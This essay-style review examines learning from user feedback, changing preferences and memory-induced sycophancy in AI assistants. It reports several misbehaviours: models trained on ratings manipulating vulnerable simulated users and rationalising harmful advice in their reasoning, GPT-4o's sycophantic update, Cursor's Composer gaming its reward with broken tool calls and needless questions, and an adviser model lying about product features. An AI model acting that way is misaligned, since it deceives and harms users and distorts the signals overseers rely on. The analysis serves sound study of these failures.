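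Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers had a model trained for therapy-style conversations write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

All the users were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial. In action-advice, for example, people who took the harmful step always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real people would have to reward bad behaviour for their result to hold. That is plausible, especially since Sharma and colleagues found that real users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

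Williams and colleagues saw similar harm in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of the settings. Larger models did less harm in therapy-talk (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to details such as whether the model had the role of a therapist and whether it had to infer who was manipulable. A developer therefore can't assume that a bigger model will be safer. Most safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would act harmfully.

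Two findings from Eshuijs and colleagues are more encouraging. In therapy-talk, larger models often earned high ratings without much harm, so getting high ratings doesn't always require manipulation. The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say and gives its earlier safety training more influence. But they too used simulated users, and their models are much less capable than current ones.

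### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

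The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. But the update also changed memory and the freshness of the data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the episode is weaker evidence against ratings than a controlled experiment would be. OpenAI said it had seen stored information make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

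OpenAI's checks before release gave mostly good results, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it could miss much the same problems as the reward it was supposed to check.

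### Learning from what people accept and do

Behaviour can be a better guide when people have a practical reason to reject bad work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor tracks whether a programmer keeps the model's edits and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. In a live comparison, training on users' reactions made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less likely.

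Composer still learned ways around the signal. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking questions is often sensible, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have kept dropping if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

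An assistant that offers help without being asked can similarly avoid rejection by keeping quiet. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, tried to prevent this in Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. Coco treats a click on its pop-up as a good sign and a dismissed or ignored pop-up as a bad one. It also searches its records for missed chances to help, such as times when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or went to an AI tool for help.

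Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system offers most of the help people want and little that they don't. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten received no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six did later. By day two, one author's own copy treated a visible "TODO" as a cue to offer help. By day five, it offered help only if the author was filling in the item, and not if they were just scrolling through the document.

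These results are promising, but the study was small and had no comparison group. The score relied on some of the same reactions that Coco learned from, and it didn't account for help that people wanted but didn't ask for.

Shao and colleagues also used simulated users to compare behaviour with description. One version of the system had an accurate written account of each user's preferences, while another learned from examples of when that user had wanted help. With the model from the week-long study, learning from examples gave a higher F1 score (0.483 against 0.393) but raised the false-alarm rate from 16% to 25%, which means more interruptions. Behaviour can evidently provide information that a description leaves out.

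Participants liked not having to give constant feedback, but several wanted to see more of what Coco had learned and to have more say in it. Coco has a screen where people can inspect and edit learned preferences, but the researchers turned editing off for the study to measure what the system learned by itself. So the rise in F1 doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the preferences behind it.

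Users may also accept help that isn't good for their agency. While one participant was studying, Coco offered to write quiz questions for her, and she kept using them. If it had offered to write her summary instead, she might have accepted just as often and learned less, but Coco would have counted both kinds of help as successes.

### Judgements made later

Asking people for feedback after they have seen the result removes some of these problems. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models as shopping advisers for simulated customers. The adviser could see every product's features, but customers depended on what it told them. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price.

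When one model was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the model falsely said that two of the three televisions had it. Liang and colleagues then simulated what happened after the purchase and asked for the rating only after the evaluator had seen the outcome. A model trained this way told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K, and satisfaction and the true score rose together. A study with real participants also found improvements in both.

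The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the adviser said. Exaggeration may raise a customer's hopes, but it doesn't change the television's resolution. Personal advice rarely has such a clear test. The runner's case comes close, because the knee either heals or it doesn't. Alice's case is much harder, because the assistant that soothed her would have received an excellent rating even a year later.

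### How revenue affects the choice

User feedback is free for a developer to collect, and as Williams and colleagues note, optimising for satisfaction or engagement also suits its commercial interests. This incentive is strongest when a company earns money from advertising or time spent, because engagement then measures both its income and, supposedly, its users' happiness. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of rising moreishness, engagement peaks at the point where the user gains nothing from the visit. A company that earns money from time spent has little reason to run a survey that would reveal this. A company that sells subscriptions has more reason to care whether users are glad they visited, although people also renew out of habit or dependence.

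*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes outputs that steer people towards prolonged or repeated use among the manipulative patterns it studies. An assistant that ended every answer with a teasing question would be an example. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning individual preferences, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system could gradually shift what people want in a profitable direction and then appear merely to serve their wishes.

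The companies say they can correct for short-term signals. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later account, it promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials look good. Neither account discusses advertising or revenue. Cursor argues that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a kind of bug report. That is fairly convincing for code, because programmers notice when it breaks, but less so for advice that feels good and does its harm slowly. Changing the business model wouldn't be enough either, because even a company with no profit motive can mistake engagement for happiness.

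### Choosing signals and noticing when they fail

The evidence supports the following procedure for a developer:

1. Start from what the person has asked for, and treat the other signals as evidence of whether they are getting it. For the runner, that means blunt advice about injuries.
2. Work out the cheapest way for the system to raise each signal. If it is flattery, concealment or a longer conversation, use the signal to find problems and give it little or no weight as a reward. A thumbs down is still useful for this, because it usually means that something went wrong.
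3. Pair each signal with one that fails in a different way. Compare time spent with a short survey, and accepted suggestions with requests for help that the system failed to anticipate. The survey can be small, since its job is to check whether the plentiful data can be trusted.
4. Ask some people again after the consequences are known, and keep at least one such measure out of training. Otherwise the system may learn to game every check the developer has.
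5. Before release, read conversations from the situations the system trained on, and look separately at people who seem vulnerable or dependent. An average over all users can easily hide harm to 2% of them.
6. Decide in advance what would stop a release, and let testers' misgivings count even when the numbers look good.

After release, the clearest sign of gaming is that ratings rise while later judgements or real outcomes get worse. Other signs are that sessions grow longer while fewer people come back, and that many people leave as soon as the product suggests a break. Developers should also watch for a system that takes fewer actions that could be rated badly, as Composer did when it asked questions to avoid risky edits. To test for targeted manipulation, they can give the system the same message with different stored traits and compare the answers. If a note that the user is trusting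 makes the advice more indulgent, developers should stop training on that signal until they know why.

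## Which preferences to serve when a person changes

A learning signal records somebody's judgement, but people's judgements change over time. Even perfect data wouldn't tell a developer whether to serve Alice as she was when she told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, when she cancelled that instruction, or after the assistant soothed her. Most developers don't face this question, because their methods treat preferences as fixed. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that people's larger goals can shift significantly over months of use, while most ways of training and testing language models assume that these goals stay fixed.

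### A model of a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

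In that model the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition rule covers the person as well as the world:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t and a_t is the system's action. The action affects both what happens next and what the person will want next. For example, Alice's assistant can change both what she has for dinner and how she feels about it.

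The same dinner may now score well by one version of Alice's evaluations and badly by another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every set of evaluations the person could come to hold. Somebody then has to decide which evaluations count. Recording θ as one more fact about the world doesn't avoid this, because the developer still has to choose which θ to use to score each step.

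### Influence compared with doing nothing

Preference influence is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues formally define a policy as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of how their cognitive state develops, compared with the system doing nothing at every step. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

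This definition is deliberately broad. It includes accidental side effects and a tutor getting a child interested in geometry, so influence in this sense isn't necessarily bad.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the system. Researchers who study social media have compared recommendation algorithms with a chronological feed, random recommendations, other algorithms and no platform at all, and they disagree about which comparison is right. For Alice, the comparison could be with a silent assistant, an assistant without memory, or the friend she would have phoned instead. After a year, nobody can observe what she would be like if she had never had an assistant. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is difficult to determine and advise more caution about influence where it is hardest to determine. That advice probably applies to a conversational assistant most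 of the time.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores the content at −100 and being left alone at +10. Altered Bob scores the content at +100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step:

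| Steps | Show the content every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

The system does best by leaving Bob alone over one or two steps, but from three steps on it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, and every further step adds 100 instead of 10. A stronger objection from Bob at the start would only delay this. If he scored the first exposure at −10,000, influencing him would still give the higher total over 113 steps, and an assistant can exchange that many messages with someone in a few days.

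Defending this objective on the grounds that altered Bob really does enjoy the content assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale. Ordinary Bob could object that he would have given a far lower score had he known it would be outweighed. Altered Bob could then raise his own score in response, and the two could go on like this indefinitely.

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where maximizing the total goes against what the person wants both before and after they change. The person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. They prefer inaction by 5 points each time, but the system gets a higher total by influencing them at every step but the last, because the changed person scores both options higher.

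Most people's reaction to the same numbers can reverse when the story changes. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 when tired, but at +100 when energised, when she is glad to be pushed. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Many people would side with energised Diana and with ordinary Bob, but no formula that uses only the numbers can produce both judgments.

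### Eight answers to whose evaluations count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

| Objective | Whose evaluations it uses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment, added up | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays off even in one step |
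| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks people into old preferences and may make their later selves miserable |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have come to hold without the system | Can't help anyone improve on that course, and can still lead to influence |
| Constrained | The person's at each moment, but only under policies that leave their preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out good influence, and often leaves inaction as the only option |
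| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Still allows influence that works in one step, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Those of one version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unambiguously desirable | Those of every version the person could become, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |

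The last objective works well when a person's possible selves agree on something. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage Taylor towards either one. Bob's two selves agree on nothing, so the system has to leave him alone.

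### How serving old preferences locks a person in

A system that serves people's initial preferences gains nothing from making those people easier to please later, but its behavior depends on when the developer recorded the preferences. If the developer recorded Bob's after he became a conspiracy theorist, showing him conspiracy content for three steps scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300. If he somehow returned to his ordinary self, the highest-scoring policy would be to make him a conspiracy theorist again, against his wishes at the time.

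This is preference lock-in, where a system holds people to their earlier preferences and hinders legitimate change. Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case involving a therapy chatbot and its user, Charlie. The developer learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, then trains the chatbot to satisfy those wishes over long conversations. The chatbot encourages the patterns, although he might have come to question them on his own. Updating his preferences every few months may not help, because by then he may repeat what the chatbot has reinforced.

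A person may also have wanted an old preference to count even if they later changed their mind. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. If the old desire still counted in full, he would have a strong reason to write poems even though he no longer wanted to, a conclusion he thinks most people would find hard to believe.

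Carroll and colleagues adapt this into the case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he hates it and scores each step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It changes what he wants but keeps acting on what he used to want, and the example could be modified to make his later self arbitrarily unhappy. The natural-shift objective also leads the assistant to make him a poet and keep him one, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition and never tested it.

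### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove the incentive

Bob's system didn't influence him when it planned only two steps ahead, so a developer might hope to prevent influence by keeping the horizon short. Some influence takes time. A system can't learn to cultivate an addiction over weeks if training scores it one reply at a time, and even if a slow strategy is possible, a short horizon may end before the strategy produces any reward.

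But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets the next click and erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step chooses it. Flattery in a single reply works in much the same way. A longer horizon can discourage both by including the later loss of trust, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The same change could let a recommender discover strategies that build addiction.

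Suppose a person can evaluate things in only two ways and moves from the first to the second only if an AI system takes a particular action. The change is permanent, and the outcome of every action is certain. Carroll and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if the system can earn a higher average reward per step in the long run after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will change them. This holds even if making the change lowers the reward at first, because the loss becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

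Real people rarely fit those conditions. Even Bob doesn't, since he recovers when the system does nothing, although his totals follow the same pattern. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a particular training method would find the influential policy. The models did find it in the previous section's training experiments with simulated users, which are better evidence on this question.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A video site may choose one recommendation at a time, using a prediction of how long the user will watch over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a site that keeps retraining its predictor on the results ends up with the same policy as a system that planned the session from the start.

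### Four of the objectives applied to Alice

Alice has now asked her assistant to ignore her old instruction and order a burger. Four of the objectives lead to quite different behaviour:

- Under the initial objective, the assistant refuses. This respects her attempt to bind herself, but it would also refuse if her health had recovered and she had thought the matter over.
- Under the real-time objective, it orders the burger. Over a long horizon it also soothes her worries, because a contented Alice will score later meals more highly.
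- Under the final objective, it soothes her as early and as thoroughly as it can. Only her eventual approval counts.
- Under the unambiguously desirable objective, it may not soothe her, since the earlier Alice would object. Whether it may order the burger depends on what she would do without it. If she would order the same meal through the restaurant's app, the earlier Alice is no worse off. If the extra effort would have stopped her, the assistant has to decline.

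The last case depends heavily on a fact that nobody is likely to know. The model also cannot directly represent the distinctive feature of Alice's first request, which is that it was a preference about which of her future preferences to act on. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest letting people evaluate the changes in themselves as well as the outcomes.

### Which changes are legitimate

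A developer could avoid choosing an objective by acting only on legitimate changes. Changes that come from learning are the easiest to accept. If the runner cuts her mileage because she finds out that running so much is hurting her knee, her new preference serves the same goal with better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that such cases are only part of the problem. People also change through drift, an act of will or a transformative experience, and in those cases the later preference isn't better informed than the earlier one.

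Parfit distinguishes losing a desire from changing one's mind about its worth. If Alice now thinks she was too anxious about food, she can reasonably ignore her earlier desire, because it rested on a judgement she now rejects. If she still thinks her earlier self was right and regards the change as a corruption, the earlier view deserves more weight. An assistant can ask her which is the case, since it can't tell from her ordering a burger.

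Parfit also notes that some desires are conditional on the person still having them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Other desires don't have this condition, and as an example he imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and then losing interest. If all his desires counted equally, no matter when he had them, he might have to keep donating to the cause for the rest of his life. He thinks this conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to treat all times alike.

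The same problem arises with future preferences. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those later values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his current ones. This is a reason for an assistant not to overrule people's current preferences in favor of those it predicts they will have. But Parfit was asking what people have reason to do for themselves, and his argument doesn't cover a system that helps cause the change it predicts.

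Philosophers have proposed judging changes that somebody else causes by whether the person approves of them. Carroll and colleagues discuss one such test from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Soothing Alice would pass this test, which seems wrong. Richard Pettigrew points out that the nudge may have altered the judgement, and suggests requiring approval both before and after. That protects Alice, but it also blocks changes that people come to value only after making them.

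Another approach is to look at how the change came about. A change is more likely to be legitimate if the person chose to start it, understood what was happening and could have stopped or reversed it. Alice's change could be considered legitimate if she read about nutrition and talked it over with her doctor, but not if an assistant caused it by quietly adjusting its tone for months. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

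Self-direction is hard to define, though. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes a dilemma. If people's new values follow from their old ones, they have only worked out who they already were. If the new values break with the old ones, it is hard to see how the people changed themselves. Callard's answer is aspiration, in which people work towards a value they only partly grasp so far. Someone who takes up running to find out what other runners see in it is aspiring, and an assistant that served only her current tastes would hinder her.

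A developer also cannot treat every outside influence as suspect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people construct preferences partly through tools, other people and their own actions. For example, after a difficult choice, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Schools and public health campaigns try to shape preferences on purpose. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that alignment should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. This is reasonable, but it does not settle which influences are acceptable.

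### Helping without a theory of optimal help

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of optimal behaviour will resolve these cases, but they are cautiously optimistic because people regularly help friends, pupils and patients in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of what is best for someone who changes. They compare this to voting, which societies use successfully despite proofs that no method of combining preferences has every desirable property.

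This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers must solve the philosophy first. It is less reassuring about a system trained to maximise a score, because the training searches through millions of conversations for whatever earns approval, and a friend doesn't. People can also usually see what a friend is trying to do and argue back. Some researchers would instead reward a system for increasing what people can do, an option discussed in the section on how much to do for a person. The practical rules below are more modest and give people some say in which of their preferences the assistant serves as they change.

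### Commitments made in advance

Economists have long studied people who expect to be tempted and restrict their own future choices. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives the example of someone who worries about overspending and puts most of their money into a savings scheme that makes withdrawals difficult or costly. In one of the paper's models, a slightly bigger reward on the last step is enough for the person to complete the whole plan, because at each earlier step they can foresee that they will carry on.

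*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft commitments, which change a person's incentives, from hard ones, which remove options. Alice's order resembles a hard commitment, but she can still open another app. The assistant could hold her to it more firmly only if she couldn't switch the assistant off or bypass it, and few people should want one like that. Soft commitments, such as a reminder or a delay, are usually enough to interrupt an impulse and do less damage if the person has really changed.

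The assistant should settle the terms when the person makes the commitment, because later it will have to interpret them for someone who disagrees. Alice's assistant could ask her four things:

1. What does the commitment cover? "No takeaway burgers on weeknights" leaves less to argue about than "nothing unhealthy".
2. Should it hold even if she later feels differently? This is Parfit's question about Venice, and she can answer it best herself.
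3. How can she cancel it? She might decide that a request made in the morning takes effect at once, while one made after nine at night takes effect the next day.
4. When does it end unless she renews it?

If Alice then asks for a burger at ten at night, the assistant can show her what she wrote and tell her when a cancellation would take effect. It shouldn't lecture her or pretend that the restaurant is closed. It also shouldn't infer a commitment from her habits, because ordering salads for a month isn't the same as asking to be refused a burger.

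### Waiting periods and asking again

Waiting periods work best against short-lived wants. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger and arousal change what people choose, and that people often plan to wait for a larger reward but switch to a smaller, earlier one when it is close. Twenty minutes may be enough to tell a craving from a considered decision. The delay should depend on the stakes, perhaps minutes for a burger and days for emptying a savings account. There should be no delay if waiting could cause harm. If a diet is making Alice ill, she needs to be able to drop it immediately.

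A delay does nothing about slow influence. If the assistant has spent a year soothing Alice, she will want the same thing tomorrow.

Asking again at intervals can catch slower changes, including those the person hasn't thought to mention, but it is better to ask after a life event. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose users change over time, assumes that preferences rarely change one at a time. A new job may alter someone's working habits, commute and financial priorities together. In the benchmark's simulations, each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, and when it does, it changes two to five connected ones. So when the runner mentions a new baby, her assistant could ask whether her training goals and preferred reminder times still suit her.

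The wording of a question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran describe the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though both express the same odds. "Do you still want to keep up your healthy eating?" and "Shall I stop blocking your favourite food?" could get different answers from Alice on the same day. It would be fairer for the assistant to quote her original instruction, offer to keep, change or drop it, and use the same neutral wording each time. If people ask which to choose, the assistant should keep its opinion separate from the question.

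### Letting old preferences fade

Asking about everything would be tiresome, so a system can also give old evidence less weight automatically. A simple rule halves the weight of each piece of evidence after a fixed period:

weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of six months, a remark from a year ago counts a quarter as much as one from today. A shorter half-life favours plasticity over stability.

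*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) provides some evidence that a single rate of updating won't suit every preference. It covers 1,554 histories of people's engagement with particular categories of content. In 77% of them, people returned to the same category over time. In 13% the interest faded, which the paper treats as a reason to give the old preference less weight. About 1% were short bursts of interest, which a system should usually treat as temporary. These figures describe what people engaged with, not what they endorsed. A recommender that keeps offering running videos could lock a person into watching them, and the data would look the same as if the person's interest had lasted on its own.

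A single departure from habit is also ambiguous. When someone who always asks a smart-home assistant for dim lights asks for bright ones, the assistant can't tell from that request alone whether the change is temporary or lasting. It can brighten the lights tonight and leave the stored preference alone until the person repeats the request or confirms the change. *AdaHome* (2026) describes a smart-home assistant and tests whether it recovers from temporary deviations and adapts to lasting shifts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for moral judgements that shift over time. It suggests reweighting the data when the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise when people's answers merely vary.

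Fading works well for preferences the system has inferred, such as a taste for a certain kind of recipe. It doesn't work for a nut allergy, and it is a poor way to end a commitment, because a commitment that works produces no new evidence that the user still wants it. If Alice goes a year without asking for fast food, her old instruction will have lost three quarters of its weight, even though she may have stopped asking because the instruction worked.

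## When stored information should shape an answer

A memory can be accurate and up to date and still not belong in an answer. The runner's marathon matters when she asks what to eat on Friday night, but almost certainly doesn't when she asks about her tax return. An assistant with a memory has to judge what is relevant every time it replies, and it can mistakenly use too much or too little of what it has stored.

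### Four ways to misuse a memory

In cross-domain leakage, information from one part of a person's life wrongly shapes an answer about another. For example, the runner asks for help with a cover letter for an accounting job, and the assistant opens the letter with her marathon. But information from another domain can also be relevant. If she asks why she is so tired at work, her training may well be the reason.

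Memory-induced sycophancy is agreement that comes from stored information about the user. Suppose a man once mentioned that he thinks antibiotics cure colds. Months later he asks how to treat a cold, and the assistant suggests that he request antibiotics. Because his new question doesn't mention his belief, he has no reason to suspect that the assistant is agreeing with it.

An assistant can also act on outdated facts, for example by recommending a café near an office the user left in the spring. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, stresses that people may never mention such changes, so the system has to infer them from indirect evidence. For example, a user who always asked about trains may start asking about parking. But *PACMI* (2026) counts using old information as an error only if the answer treats it as current, because a question about last year may need last year's facts.

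The opposite mistake is to ignore a constraint that applies. For example, a user with a nut allergy asks for a picnic dish and gets a recipe for peanut satay. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a subtler version, in which an assistant finds no past complaints about allergies and concludes that there is no risk. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) tested one memory system, Letta, on 87 safety-critical medical questions. Letta did worst where it had to apply a patient's personal constraints, answering 58.3% of those questions safely. The questions came from five patient samples, so the figure is rough.

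An assistant that used its memory less would leak less personal information and flatter users less, but it would also overlook important facts more often, such as a user's allergies. Any test of a fix therefore has to measure both how much it reduces leaks and flattery and how often it makes the assistant overlook facts it should have used.

### How a memory profile changes advice

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of real people's conversations. They asked 38 students at US colleges to use the researchers' chatbot for two weeks for anything they would normally ask an AI. The students sent an average of 90 queries each.

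The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as agreement sycophancy if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile in which a model had summarized those conversations.

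| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The changes are in percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about 30% of answers without a profile and roughly 75% with one. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, didn't get significantly worse, but it already excused the user in 41% of answers with no context.

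For three of the models, a short profile did far more harm than the conversations it came from. This may be because summarising removed details that would have tempered the model's view of the user. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile, but their design can't separate the two effects.

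They also measured perspective sycophancy, in which a model mirrors the user's viewpoint without necessarily praising or agreeing with them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Access to the conversations raised the ratings, by about a quarter to half a point, only when the model could accurately infer the student's views.

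This kind of mirroring is harder to notice than flattery. A conservative and a liberal could ask the same neutral question, get two reasonable explanations, and never learn that the explanations differed. Better memory could make the problem worse, because a model can only mirror views it has inferred.

### A benchmark built from failures

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 samples, each pairing a set of memories with a question. Of these, 200 test for leakage, 200 test for memory-induced sycophancy, and 100 need a memory for a good answer, so a model can't do well by ignoring its memories. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy.

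The researchers chose the samples by searching for failures, so these figures don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. One model wrote memories and a question, three others answered, and a judge model scored how badly the memories had distorted the answers. The search then produced variations on the samples that had caused the most distortion. The researchers tried the top samples on three further models, and people checked that the samples were realistic.

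The scoring also raises the rates. Each model answered each leakage and sycophancy sample three times and failed if any one answer was bad. If a model has probability p of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails the sample with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

so a model that goes wrong half the time would fail 87.5% of samples. Pulipaka and colleagues nevertheless say that their sycophancy results approximate the risk in deployment. That is hard to accept, since people don't choose their questions by searching for the ones most likely to trip up the assistant.

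The benchmark is better evidence about causes and about differences between models. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between samples, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which suggests that the particular memories were responsible. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage (4%) and sycophancy (59%), but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of the samples that needed them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of those samples, but 87.5% of the sycophancy samples. Across all the models, skill at using helpful memories was only weakly related to skill at avoiding harmful ones, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

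### Which step adds the error

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, attribute most of the problem to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into notes. They built a benchmark called MIST from simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or a moral dilemma. A model then answered a related multiple-choice question, given either the whole conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it got right without any history.

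On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation. When given notes, it switched 18.1% of the time using a system called Zep, 34.3% using MemOS and 41.2% using Mem0. The increase was much smaller for science and medicine, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The notes tended to include the user's misconception but omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake.

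Bensal and colleagues also separated the two explanations that the study of students left open. They found that summarising a conversation and framing it as a memory both do harm, and that summarising did more in this test. On moral questions, the rate was 12.6% when the model got the whole conversation with minimal wording around it. Presenting the same conversation in the wording used for memories raised the rate to 21.4%, and replacing the conversation with notes, still with minimal wording, raised it to 27.7%.

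*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that many errors occur when the model uses what the system has retrieved. Its 1,550 questions test whether a system can set a memory aside when the question is factual, when the memory applies to something else or when it conflicts with evidence. They also test whether the system can pick out a current preference and use it well. With three memory systems and a small model, Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. When Mem0 retrieved only a user's updated preference, the model answered correctly 53% of the time, compared with 26% when Mem0 also retrieved the old preference.

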